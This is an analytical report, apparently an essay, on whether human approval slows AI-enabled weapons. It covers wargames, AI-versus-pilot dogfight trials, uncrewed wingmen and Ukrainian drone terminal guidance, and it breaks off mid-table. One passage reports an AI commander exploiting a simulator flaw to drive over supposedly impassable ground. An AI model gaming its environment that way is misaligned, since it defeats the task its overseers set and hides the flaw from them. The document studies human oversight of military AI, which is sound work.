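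The size of that gain depends on favourable assumptions. The organisers credited the platoon with a roughly tenfold increase in combat power, but they based the robots' abilities on what companies and Army laboratories said they could build. The enemy could see the drones but could not shoot them down. The most important software, an AI that would merge all the sensor data into one clear picture, did not exist, so a neutral group of people read the data and sent the players text messages in its place. The simulated AI therefore understood the battlefield about as well as a person does.

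### Changing only the delay

We found only one simulation published since 2023 that varies the human's role in an attack and holds everything else fixed, though theses and operations-research journals may contain others. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small drone flying in from the sea at 6 metres per second towards a stretch of coast guarded by two drones and a ground robot. One of the defending drones sets off to intercept it only after radar and a radio detector have both detected something, a camera has confirmed it, and a supervisor has authorised a response.

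The researchers delayed the authorisation by 0, 5, 10 or 20 seconds after the camera's first confirmation, and ran each version 20 times.

| Delay before authorisation | Runs in which the interceptor set off | Average time from first detection to setting off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 of 20 | 12.2 s |
| 5 s | 20 of 20 | 17.2 s |
| 10 s | 20 of 20 | 22.2 s |
| 20 s | 0 of 20 | never |

The sharp drop between 10 and 20 seconds results from the researchers' settings. The intruder spends about 8.5 seconds in the camera's view, and the software treats each confirmation as valid for 10 seconds, so a decision that takes longer than about 18.5 seconds comes too late. If each confirmation stayed valid for 20 seconds, the slowest supervisor would have been in time, but the interceptor would have been sent after older information. Borghoff and colleagues make the same point and recommend setting the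 limit with the expected human decision time in mind.

The simulations did not measure whether the interceptor still reaches the intruder soon enough after a delay, which is what a military reader would most want to know. The table counts a 10-second delay as a complete success, although the intruder flies 60 metres closer in that time. The simulations also did not measure losses, because no one shot back. The supervisor was software with a timer, so it could only add delay, and the simulations did not test human judgement.

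In another part of the study, the system received forged readings from a target that didn't exist. The software confirmed the false threat in all twenty runs, ten with the supervisor set to approve and ten with it set to refuse. The system sent an interceptor every time the supervisor approved and never when it refused. Human authorisation can therefore stop an attack on a false target if the human recognises the forgery. The study couldn't test whether a person would do so, because its supervisor was a timer with a preset answer.

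CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* shows that a wargame with experienced players can be randomised. In early 2023, researchers ran its crisis games as a randomised controlled trial, with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. They varied what the players knew about a rival power's AI, but not whether anyone had to approve an attack.

### AI in command

Some Army researchers have studied whether AI can command a whole force, rather than whether it should be allowed to fire. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes a battle built in the computer game StarCraft II, in which an American-style force must cross a wadi, a dry riverbed with few crossing points. After training on 8,000 simulated battles, the AI commander scored slightly better than a human player and lost fewer units.

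The comparison was lopsided, since the AI fought 100 test battles and the human only ten. The researchers had also changed the units so that they would not fire, even in self-defence, until their commander told them to. That rule probably hurts a person giving orders with a mouse more than a program that issues them without pause. It is also unrealistic, because real soldiers don't wait for an order before they shoot back.

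Goecks and colleagues ran the same battle in OpSim, a military planning simulator, where the margin was much wider. After 212,000 practice battles in 44 hours, the AI lost 0.4 units on average, against about 4 for a program that followed rules written by military experts. It destroyed 8.4 enemy units to the other program's 5.4. It learned to fight with its tanks and armoured infantry and to keep its vulnerable units out of range. No human commander took part in this comparison.

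In early experiments, the AI also learned to exploit a simulator flaw that let it drive armoured vehicles across supposedly impassable ground. The battle was about a few crossing points, so the flaw removed the main problem the AI was meant to solve. Goecks and colleagues say researchers often miss such tricks during training and discover them only when they study the finished program's behaviour. An officer who had to approve the plan might have questioned how the vehicles would cross.

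The human did better in later work with StarCraft II. *COA-GPT* (2024) tested a language model that wrote plans for the same scenario. Its plans scored higher on average than earlier AI commanders, and higher still after a person gave feedback on them, but they led to more friendly casualties than the alternatives. A human expert who commanded the force throughout the battle lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy ones. Because an AI had earlier taken fewer casualties than a human player in this scenario, a single win for either side is weak evidence.

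### AI on the staff

AI has clearly sped up the work of planning staffs, which takes hours or days. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes two groups of 16 officer-students who used AI to test their plans in a wargame. They completed nine full turns in under three hours, while parallel groups without AI completed two at most, and many completed only one. The article equates the nine turns with 900 because the software ran hundreds of random variations within each turn. That overstates the gain, because rerunning a plan with different random outcomes doesn't produce a new plan. The number of turns also doesn't show whether the plans were good.

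An AI system can also produce a bad plan quickly. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe watching a team at the US Army War College in July 2025 ask an AI system for a plan early in a game. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw half an hour into the game, but one of them still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe the team nearly lost the game because of the mistake.

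They admit that their evidence is anecdotal, and the system ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. A current model might well have remembered the resource limits. The player's deference is harder to fix with a better model, because people have more reason to trust software that is usually right. For weapons, the episode suggests that a human in the loop can add delay without adding much judgement. A simulation that represents the human only as a delay would miss the difference between a careful supervisor and a credulous one.

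Faster decisions can also cause harm beyond the battlefield. In an earlier strategic wargame by RAND, players changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. A simulation that ends when one company has destroyed another leaves out such escalation.

### Checking games against wars

Designers can make their rules more trustworthy by testing them on past battles, but some widely used rules do badly. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, criticises a wargame of the US Army's Center for Army Analysis because its methods for calculating casualties and the point at which a unit breaks fail to reproduce real outcomes. Those methods cover ordinary troops, for whom there are centuries of records, while designers have almost no records for testing rules about autonomous robots.

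*Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) describes discussions in mid-2022 among people who had spent years designing and running RAND's games about Russia, mostly about the defence of the Baltic states. They reviewed the opening months of the war in light of those games. One participant, Sean Barnett, also co-wrote the report on the robot experiment. Because RAND published that experiment, outsiders could review it in the same way and replace its jamming rule with one based on what has since happened to radio links in Ukraine. They can't do this for SESU until someone releases its rules and results.

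## What do AI wins over human fighter pilots prove?

In the ground games, designers had to guess how well an AI would fight. Air forces have tested this by matching AI pilots against human ones, first in a simulator and later in real jets. The AI pilots have flown very well, but people chose the single opponent before each contest, so the AI never had to work out whom to attack.

### Five to nil in a simulator

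DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials were a competition among AI programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters in dogfights, close-range fights between aircraft within sight of each other. Eight teams had less than a year to build their programs before the final in August 2020. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the event from the organisers' side. A program from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, won the tournament and then beat a human pilot in all five of their one-on-one fights, with neither side starting at an advantage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that the pilot, call sign Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors.

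The rules rewarded precise aim. Both aircraft had only guns, and the simulator didn't model the bullets. Pope, Ide and colleagues explain in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) that an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone in front of its nose. Damage built up five times as fast at 500 feet as at 2,500.

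The AI could adjust its controls 50 times a second. The simulator gave it the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, without the errors a real sensor would make. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset that the organisers had designed to show the same information, but he had to read the display before acting on it. According to GTRI, a Georgia Tech institute that entered a rival program, the headset was also a handicap because fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality.

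Heron's program won most of the fights with what DeMay and colleagues call "quick kills at the merge", the moment when two aircraft first meet. It flew straight at Banger and fired. Fighter pilots seldom take such shots, which are hard to aim, and Air Force training rules discourage them, for example by forbidding pilots to pass within 500 feet of the other jet. The AI kept within the forces that a real F-16 can withstand, but it didn't have to follow the training rules, and Banger said afterwards that this had helped it.

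A real air force could relax those rules in wartime, and it could accept a higher risk of collision if nobody was on board. That advantage would come from the empty cockpit, so it would remain even if a person on the ground or in another jet had to approve the target.

Heron's program is unlikely to have won all five fights by luck, because Lockheed Martin's program, which lost the tournament final to it by 16 kills to 4, also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course five to nil. Five fights are still a small sample, and a program that wins only 55 per cent of its fights would win five in a row about one time in 20. Banger lasted longer each round and escaped the first few passes of the last one with sharp manoeuvres, but never hit the AI. With more rounds Banger might have found a weakness, as people have with some superhuman game-playing programs.

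The AI's perfect information is a more serious objection. DeMay and colleagues call it unrealistic. In Aviation Today (2020), Justin Mock, a weapons school graduate who co-hosted the broadcast, called the AI's targeting "superhuman" but warned that no pilot in real combat has perfect information about both aircraft. The Lockheed team found by accident that tiny errors can decide a fight. Its program's outputs differed by about one part in a million between graphics chips, and repeated 50 times a second, those differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. This finding gives no reason to think that errors would favour the human on average, and engineers needed to fly the software with real sensors to learn whether they would.

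### From the simulator to a real jet

AlphaDogfight was a preliminary to DARPA's larger Air Combat Evolution programme. That programme put AI pilots into the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force's test pilot school had modified for experiments. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) lists 12 flights in the first half of December 2022. Some tested dogfighting and others combat beyond visual range, where pilots find each other with sensors and fire long-range missiles. The opponents were still simulated. DARPA (2023) reported some differences from the simulator results but no major problems.

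In September 2023 the AI-flown X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, the first such contest in actual flight according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). Defense News (2024) reports that over two weeks the jets flew at up to 1,200 miles per hour and came within 2,000 feet of each other, sometimes nose to nose. Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between AI programs, but they never had to take over. The aircraft had made 21 test flights by then, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place.

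Officials said the AI had performed well, but they wouldn't say how often it had won. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, told reporters that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the tests (Defense One, 2024). He said the purpose was to show that people could test such software safely.

That is a reasonable purpose, and a score alone would have been hard to interpret because the AI began some of the fights at a disadvantage and the testers were comparing several programs with different abilities. But a score would have shown how much of the AI's 2020 advantage remained. The simulator programs had not learned to follow safety rules. For the X-62A, the team wrote such rules into the software, and Breaking Defense reports that it never broke the human norms for safe flight. An AI that must follow those norms can't freely use the close head-on attacks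 that beat Banger. The September flights prove that AI can fly a real dogfight safely, but without the results we can't tell whether it flies one better than a good pilot.

The Air Force has since become more confident in the software. In May 2024, an AI-flown F-16 carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

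The flights of April 2026 bear more directly on the objection about perfect information, because the X-62A carried a pod that finds other aircraft by their heat. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI programs used the pod's data to make 27 intercepts in eight flights. The target was a T-38 training jet, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). So the software can find and approach a real aircraft using a real sensor. An intercept is easier than a fight, though, because the AI only has to reach a good position.

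By July 2026 AI was also flying a converted standard F-16, whose pilot turns the software on and off with a switch. DARPA (2026) plans to use a group of these jets to test combat between several aircraft beyond visual range. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who was then running the work, said that "many hard questions remain" about how AI would perform in the confusion of a real war.

### Combat at long range

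Sweden held such a test sooner, against a crewed opponent. On 28 May 2025 a Gripen E, a fighter made by the Swedish company Saab, first flew with Centaur, an AI pilot from the German company Helsing. On the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur fought a Gripen D with a human pilot. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes encounters at different starting distances, speeds and angles. Both sides had help from a radar aircraft, but in some encounters the testers cut off Centaur's outside data to see how well it coped.

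Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire simulated missiles. A safety pilot could take back control at any time, according to Helsing (2025). This is close to the supervised arrangement that AlphaDogfight left out. But the companies published no score and didn't describe any flights in which Centaur fired by itself, so the supervised flights can't be compared with fully autonomous ones.

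Helsing says Centaur already has "human-level" abilities in complex missions. Marcus Wandt, a Saab test pilot and executive who flew with it, said some pilots would still have a chance against an opponent with AI support, but that this would change fast. Both companies hope to sell the technology, and even the judgement of someone who has flown with it is weaker evidence than a list of results.

Saab revealed in autumn 2026 that it had also been flying its own AI programs on the Gripen E for about two years. Their tasks include keeping enemies out of an area and judging how much damage an attack has done, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026). Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, said they were ready for operational use and that the Swedish forces might need from months to several years to integrate them. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies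 Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) reports that the software has flown the aircraft in combat scenarios beyond visual range. Saab wants it to work both with a pilot in the cockpit and in uncrewed aircraft, according to the same article. Saab has not published a win rate for these programs either.

### Fast flying and fast decisions

An AI pilot's speed is a great advantage in aiming a gun. If two jets fly straight at each other, each at 600 miles per hour, they cross the whole AlphaDogfight gun range, from 3,000 feet apart to 500, in about 1.4 seconds. The software can correct its aim about 70 times in that period. No one could approve each burst of fire that quickly, so an air force that required such approval would lose this kind of fight.

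Approving the target is a separate decision, which a person can make before the shooting starts, as with the armed robots. If the pilot needs seven seconds and starts deciding when the jets are a little under three miles apart, they will approve the target just as the jets enter gun range. The software can then do all the flying and aiming against that one aircraft, so human approval would not remove any of the advantages the AI had over Banger.

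DARPA had a similar division of labour in mind from the start. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Colonel Dan Javorsek, who then managed the programme, imagined an AI handling tasks such as dogfighting while the pilot on board supervised several aircraft as a "battle manager". The Air Force's planned uncrewed wingmen, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, follow from the same idea. DARPA describes its converted F-16s as having a human "on the loop", but in those tests the human supervises the flying, not an attack.

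Pilots have more time at long range, but a delay can still matter. At the same closing speed, jets 40 miles apart would meet in two minutes. If one pilot starts a seven-second approval only when the enemy comes within missile range, the jets will be 2.3 miles closer before that pilot fires, and an enemy with equally good missiles will have fired first. A pilot who has approved the target in advance only has to respond to the software's cue. If that takes one second, the jets close by a third of a mile.

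Early approval is harder when nobody is sure what the target is. Beyond visual range, a pilot may have to judge from sensor data whether an aircraft is hostile, and new aircraft may appear in the middle of a fight. If a person must approve every change of target, the AI could miss some chances to fire. But software is also most likely to attack the wrong aircraft in these cases. One-on-one trials with a known opponent measure neither risk. Saab has talked of simulating two AI-assisted Gripens against two crewed aircraft. Running that simulation with and without requiring the pilot to approve each target would be far more informative than another one-on-one trial.

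### How often does a close turn decide the fight?

DARPA chose dogfights largely because they make a good test. Valpiani told Defense News that dogfighting was an important challenge for trust in autonomy because it is dangerous and hard to master. Pope and colleagues point out that pilots must learn its basic manoeuvres before moving on to more complicated missions. Both reasons would hold even if dogfights had become rare in war.

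Saab considers combat beyond visual range the most critical part of air fighting, and TWZ writes that the air war in Ukraine has demonstrated this too. A count of how pilots shot down their opponents would be better evidence than this general judgement, but the direction of research supports it. Saab and Helsing started with long-range combat and left close combat as a possible extension, and DARPA has moved from dogfights to long-range fights among several aircraft.

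The value of winning dogfights depends on how many fights become dogfights. Suppose two air forces are evenly matched and one in ten of their fights ends in a dogfight. If one side gets an AI that wins every dogfight, its overall win rate rises from 50 per cent to 55. A better radar or missile that raised its win rate at long range from 50 per cent to 60 would help more, bringing its overall win rate to 59 per cent. If half of the fights ended in dogfights, the AI would raise the overall win rate to 75 per cent.

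Sweden has a small air force and has to plan for a large Russian attack, and TWZ suggests that AI could also help a few Gripen pilots decide which of many incoming aircraft to deal with first. The software would then be helping to choose targets, which it never did in the duels. A pilot could still approve its list if there was time to check it.

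## What do trials of crewed jets with uncrewed wingmen show?

The duels between AI and human pilots did not test the arrangement that air forces are now buying, in which software flies an uncrewed jet and a person decides when it fires. The US Air Force calls such a jet a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), though many people call it a loyal wingman. It flies with crewed fighters, carries sensors, jammers or missiles, and is cheap enough to risk losing. The Air Force has ordered two types, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril, whose prototypes are called the YFQ-42 and YFQ-44. It wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026), and the first should enter service around the end of the decade.

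### What the software does and what the person does

Anduril described the Fury's first missile shot in a statement quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026). The drone took off, and the company's Lattice software received a target track, a running estimate of another aircraft's position and course. An operator then told the drone to engage that target, and it fired.

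The same division of work is a rule for the whole programme. In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force promises that its CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. A person is therefore in the loop for each attack, even though nobody steers the aircraft.

General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, was quoted in that release saying more loosely that the tests show the drones can carry out the firing sequence by themselves "within pilot-defined parameters". If those parameters are one particular track and a time limit, the pilot has chosen the target. But they could also be "any hostile aircraft in this area for the next ten minutes", which would leave the software to choose among the targets that fit. In the July test the pilot chose the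 target, as the Air Force's rule seems to require. But a drone that can attack a target chosen by the pilot could probably select its own with few changes.

The pilot sends the drone short commands. In a test at Edwards Air Force Base in early 2026, an F-22 directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone that stands in for the new ones. Army Recognition reports that the data link carried manoeuvres, waypoints and tasks, such as flying a patrol or engaging an airborne threat. The drone's software then has to work out how to do each task. A ground operator can also give the commands. Military Times (2026) reported in February that a YFQ-42A followed a ground operator's commands for more than four hours in its first semi-autonomous mission.

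The drone can send back what its sensors detect. A track is only a few numbers, so a CCA should work over a poor link much better than a drone that someone steers by video, unless the pilot wants to see an image before deciding whether an unknown aircraft is hostile.

The Air Force's release says the operator is in command "at all times" but not what the drone does when the link fails. Under a strict reading of the rule, a drone that has lost its link can't start a new attack. It could still fly home, keep jamming enemy radars or carry on as a decoy. It might also finish an attack that the pilot ordered before the link dropped, if the order allows for that. A supervised team would then lose much less firepower to jamming, as happens when drone crews approve their targets early.

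### Missiles fired at real and digital targets

Four uncrewed wingmen have now fired air-to-air missiles. Trevithick describes the shots by the Turkish and Australian aircraft and the Fury, and *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) describes the most recent one.

| Aircraft | Country | Date | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilelma | Turkey | December 2025 | A real target drone, for one of two missiles |
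| MQ-28 Ghost Bat | Australia | December 2025 | A real jet-powered target drone |
| YFQ-44A Fury | United States | Announced 15 July 2026 | Digital |
| YFQ-42A Vengeance | United States | Announced 30 November 2026 | Digital |

A digital target exists only as data, so there is nothing for the missile to hit. The Fury's missile was also inert, according to an Air Force spokesperson cited in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Vengeance also fired at a digital target. It launched its missile from an internal bay, which helps a stealthy aircraft stay hard to detect. The American shots show that a person's order can reach a drone and that the missile then leaves the aircraft safely. These are necessary engineering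 steps, but the tests were far from combat conditions.

The Australian trial tested more of the attack because its missile successfully engaged a target drone. But the testers had supplied the target, and everyone knew what it was. As in the AI dogfights, there was no real risk of choosing the wrong aircraft, so a human check had no such mistake to prevent.

American fighter pilots have only just begun to command the new drones in flight. In the summer of 2026, crewed jets flew alongside both types without controlling them (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). In early October, an F-22 pilot took control of one YFQ-44A. The pilot gave it "high-level tactical directives", and its software carried out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

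*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November that Shield AI's Hivemind software had flown several CCAs in formation for the first time. The aircraft also practised tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. Formation flying doesn't involve choosing targets, although the same kind of software could later choose them.

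The next step is Emerald Flag, a large exercise with many other aircraft. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, report that two drones of each type flew roughly 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for it at the start of December. They will join older and newer crewed fighters in a mock offensive against enemy aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit is preparing the drones for service, expected the exercise to build trust in them and to answer basic questions, such as whether "the button I push to say 'target'" works. No results had come out by 3 December. Australia's MQ-28 took part in a similar exercise in the Pacific, Valiant Shield, earlier in the year.

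The production orders don't show that supervised teams win, because the Air Force announced them in June, a month before one of these drones first fired a missile and about four months before a fighter pilot first controlled one in the air. The Air Force's willingness to build a large force around human approval is some evidence that its leaders don't expect approval to be ruinous. But they may also have legal and political reasons for keeping it, or they may expect to relax the rule later.

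None of these trials flew the same drones with and without human approval. The American tests could make that comparison safely, because the drones take simulated shots at digital aircraft and a mistake would hurt nobody. Testers could mix hostile, friendly and civilian tracks, add realistic sensor errors, and have an operator approve each target in only half of the flights.

### Drones that go in first

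The best-known American wargame about CCAs suggests that they could do much more than follow a fighter. The Mitchell Institute's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Operations* describes a 2023 game about defending Taiwan in 2030. Three Blue teams, with players from the Air Force and industry, each planned a different air mission. One had to suppress the air defences on groups of Chinese warships, another had to clear enemy fighters from the path of American strike aircraft, and the third had to protect the tankers and radar planes that support other aircraft. A Red team playing the Chinese military studied the Blue plans and looked for ways to defeat them.

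The teams could choose from a list of drones. For the first two days of the war, they overwhelmingly picked large numbers of cheap ones that could launch from the ground or from other aircraft, away from air bases. These drones would confuse the Chinese defences and make them waste missiles. For the next two weeks, the teams shifted to more capable drones that could return to base and carry air-to-air weapons.

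The team assigned to clear away enemy fighters sent its drones in ahead of the crewed jets to absorb shots and provoke the defenders into revealing themselves. The jets and more drones could then attack in a second wave. From plans like this, the Mitchell Institute concluded that CCAs "can be more than adjuncts to crewed aircraft" and could operate as lead forces.

A drone that goes in ahead of the fighters doesn't have to be fully autonomous, because a person on the ground or in a radar plane can still direct it. Much of the first wave's work also involves no attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defenders have 100 missiles ready and fire two at each of 30 decoys. That would leave only 40 missiles for the fighters, without any drone having to choose a target.

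Human approval is likely to fail most often for armed drones in the first wave, because they are furthest from friendly radios and closest to enemy jammers. The organisers asked the teams to work out how much autonomy their plans required, but the institute's main conclusions are about the drones' numbers, range, weapons and bases. They don't compare plans in which drones wait for human approval with plans in which drones act without it.

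The Mitchell Institute also argues that drones help crewed fighters to shoot first. An enemy fighter with a longer-ranged radar and missile can fire before the American pilot has seen it. A drone flying ahead can detect that enemy earlier and send back a track accurate enough to aim with. If this gives the pilot an extra 30 miles of warning, and the two sides close at 1,200 miles per hour, the pilot gains 90 seconds. A seven-second approval uses little of that time, so a supervised team could be much quicker to shoot than a fighter without drones. Unless its pilots approved targets in advance, the team would still be seven seconds behind an enemy whose equally good drones could fire without human approval.

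The game is weak evidence of how well the drones would fight. The Mitchell Institute is the research arm of the Air & Space Forces Association, which promotes American air power and supports the Air Force. Some of the players came from the industry that makes such aircraft, and others from the Air Force, which would fly them. The institute ends its briefing by calling for large numbers of CCAs this decade and more Air Force funding. It also insists that the drones should come in addition to new crewed fighters, which suits the Air Force because it wants both. The teams' choice of tactics is more informative than the enthusiasm for the drones, because several teams with different missions all wanted drones that could draw fire.

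### Cockpit or command centre?

If drones can work far from any fighter, militaries have to decide who commands them. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?*, by the strategist Benjamin Jensen and three military officers, compares command by a pilot in a nearby jet with command by staff in a command centre. A pilot can react quickly when the fight changes, while the staff see more of the war and can concentrate aircraft from many places on one objective, which the military calls unity of effort. CSIS recommends different arrangements for different missions.

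| Mission | Who should command the drones | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking out and fighting enemy aircraft | Pilot | The situation changes quickly |
| Defending a large area against aircraft and missiles | Command centre or radar plane | Many defences on land, at sea and in the air must work together |
| Attacking known supply routes and depots | Command centre | Planners must choose targets carefully and coordinate strikes |
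| Searching an area for mobile ground targets | Pilot | Nobody knows beforehand exactly where the targets are |
| Supporting troops in contact with the enemy | Controller on the ground | Only someone close by can follow the battle |

In one of the paper's examples, two F-35s with four drones each meet more enemy aircraft than expected. The flight leader orders the drones to jam and harass the enemy while the crewed jets pull back to regroup. A distant staff would probably take too long to give that order. In another example, F-35s are hunting enemy fighters when a command centre learns that a second enemy force is about to attack an important support aircraft hundreds of miles away. The command centre sends the drones to protect it and leaves the F-35s to carry on at greater risk. The flight leader might not have known about the threat, and would have had good reason to keep the drones.

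The scenarios are fictional, with a deliberately abstract enemy, and Jensen and his co-authors didn't run an experiment. They assume both sides can still use space and cyber support, which favours a distant command centre because long links often depend on satellites. They want the Air Force to test the options in wargames and exercises.

Both options put a person in charge, so the paper can't show what disadvantages supervision has compared with full autonomy. It does suggest that they depend on where the supervisor sits. A pilot has a shorter link to the uncrewed aircraft but is busy flying and staying alive. Staff in a command centre have more time to check a target, but an enemy has more chances to cut their link. An air force that tried only one option might blame human control for a delay that a supervisor in the other position would have avoided.

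CSIS also uses "in the loop" in a way that could hide a loss of control. It expects drones to attack supply routes autonomously on planned missions, and says humans remain in the loop because they encode the rules of engagement. But if a drone chooses which trucks to attack and nobody can intervene, humans are out of the loop for those attacks.

### How many drones can a fighter pilot handle?

The F-22 will be the first jet to control CCAs, and its only pilot already has to fly, watch for threats and use the jet's own weapons. On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, told a conference that operators in general face a "massive cognitive load" and that the Air Force could end up "drowning people in the data" once it connects everything. Trevithick reports that the Air Force hasn't made clear how many drones one person should manage. Past proposals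 range from three to eight per fighter.

People who have tried controlling drones from a cockpit give similar warnings. Michael Atwood, a General Atomics executive, flew in a jet with a tablet for controlling drones and found it "really hard to fly the airplane" while thinking about another one, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. John Clark, who then ran Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, thought tablets were probably the fastest way to start experimenting but might not be the final answer. Both companies sell control systems, so they have little reason to exaggerate the difficulty, although they may have a better alternative to sell. These accounts don't measure how performance falls as the number of drones rises.

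The fan-out formula shows why eight drones would be difficult for a pilot to manage. If each drone needs 15 seconds of attention every two minutes, a person with nothing else to do could manage eight. A pilot who spends three-quarters of the time on the F-22 has only 30 seconds in every two minutes for drones, which is enough for two. To manage eight, the pilot would need drones that could work alone for almost eight minutes at a time. Two groups of jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour would cover about 160 miles in eight minutes, so the software would have to handle most of the approach to a fight without the pilot's help.

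Better flying and navigation software could provide that without choosing any targets. Approving attacks is a smaller job, but if eight drones request approval at once and each answer takes seven seconds, the last drone waits 56 seconds, while the two sides close by almost 19 miles. A pilot could avoid most of this wait by approving a specific enemy formation as a group and letting the software decide which drone shoots at which aircraft. The Pentagon counts that group approval as a human choice of target.

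Someone else could also take over some of the drones. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want to be able to pass control of them to one another, and the Air Force is considering other fighters as controllers, including the F-15E, which has a second crew member. Cropsey proposes a display that makes the decision about what to shoot largely intuitive. That would save time, but making approval very easy may also make it harder to notice a wrong target.

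Pilots also have to trust the drones, or they will interrupt them as soldiers did in the SESU simulations. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, thinks simulations and exercises will be the key to building that trust. Simulations could also measure workload by giving a pilot one drone, then three, then eight, and including a few friendly aircraft that look hostile. The October flight paired one F-22 with one drone, so it couldn't show how many drones it takes before a pilot starts approving targets without checking them.

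## How much has machine guidance raised drone hit rates in Ukraine?

Ukrainian crews already use in combat the arrangement being rehearsed with the American wingmen, in which a person chooses the target and software flies the drone to it. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025), Kateryna Bondar reports that this raises the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. That is a fivefold increase at the midpoints of the two ranges. A crew can then often deal with a target using one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

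### From lock-on to impact

First-person-view (FPV) drones, the small attack drones that pilots steer by video, tend to lose their radio link near the end of the flight. As the drone descends, hills and buildings block the signal, and portable jammers around valuable Russian equipment disrupt it within about 200 to 300 metres. CSIS reports that the signal can also lag by two or three seconds, in which time a truck at 80 km/h travels 44 to 67 metres.

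A small computer on the drone runs the terminal guidance. On the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, the pilot first enters a PIN, so that Russian soldiers who capture the drone can't use its targeting function. The pilot then flies the drone by hand towards the target area. If jamming breaks the link, a cruise-control mode can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot looks for a target on the video, checks it in an enlarged view and locks the software onto it, after which the drone steers itself. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim, for example towards the thinner armour on a tank.

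The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a rival module called TFL-1 from a camera and a small computer board. After the pilot flips a switch, one program follows the target while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves. The software doesn't have to determine whether the target is worth attacking, which makes the task much easier and helps explain why the module costs only $50 to $100.

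According to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, TFL-1 takes over guidance for the last 400 to 500 metres. The drone covers that distance in 14 to 18 seconds at 100 km/h, and it locks on before it comes within range of a typical portable jammer. If the link drops after lock-on, CSIS describes the drone as completing the attack without a human in the loop, but a person has already approved the target.

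### Where the 80 per cent comes from

Bondar spoke to Ukrainian military officials and to Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and writes that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct. Their agreement is better evidence than one company's advertising, but it isn't a count of attacks, and some of them had products to sell. They may also have been repeating a number that was already circulating. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official had predicted to Reuters that AI-guided drones could hit about 80 per cent of the time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*.

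The hit rate for ordinary drones is just as uncertain. The official said that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent. In the CSIS interviews, front-line operators gave 10 to 15 per cent for most missions and 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. A National Guard drone commander who goes by the name Michael said that a skilled pilot with a good, properly configured set-up can also reach 80 per cent, according to Euromaidan Press's summary of a Forbes article by David Hambling.

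The gain from guidance depends heavily on which of these pilots the guided drone replaces.

| Who flies the unguided drone | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Gain if guidance raises the rate to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
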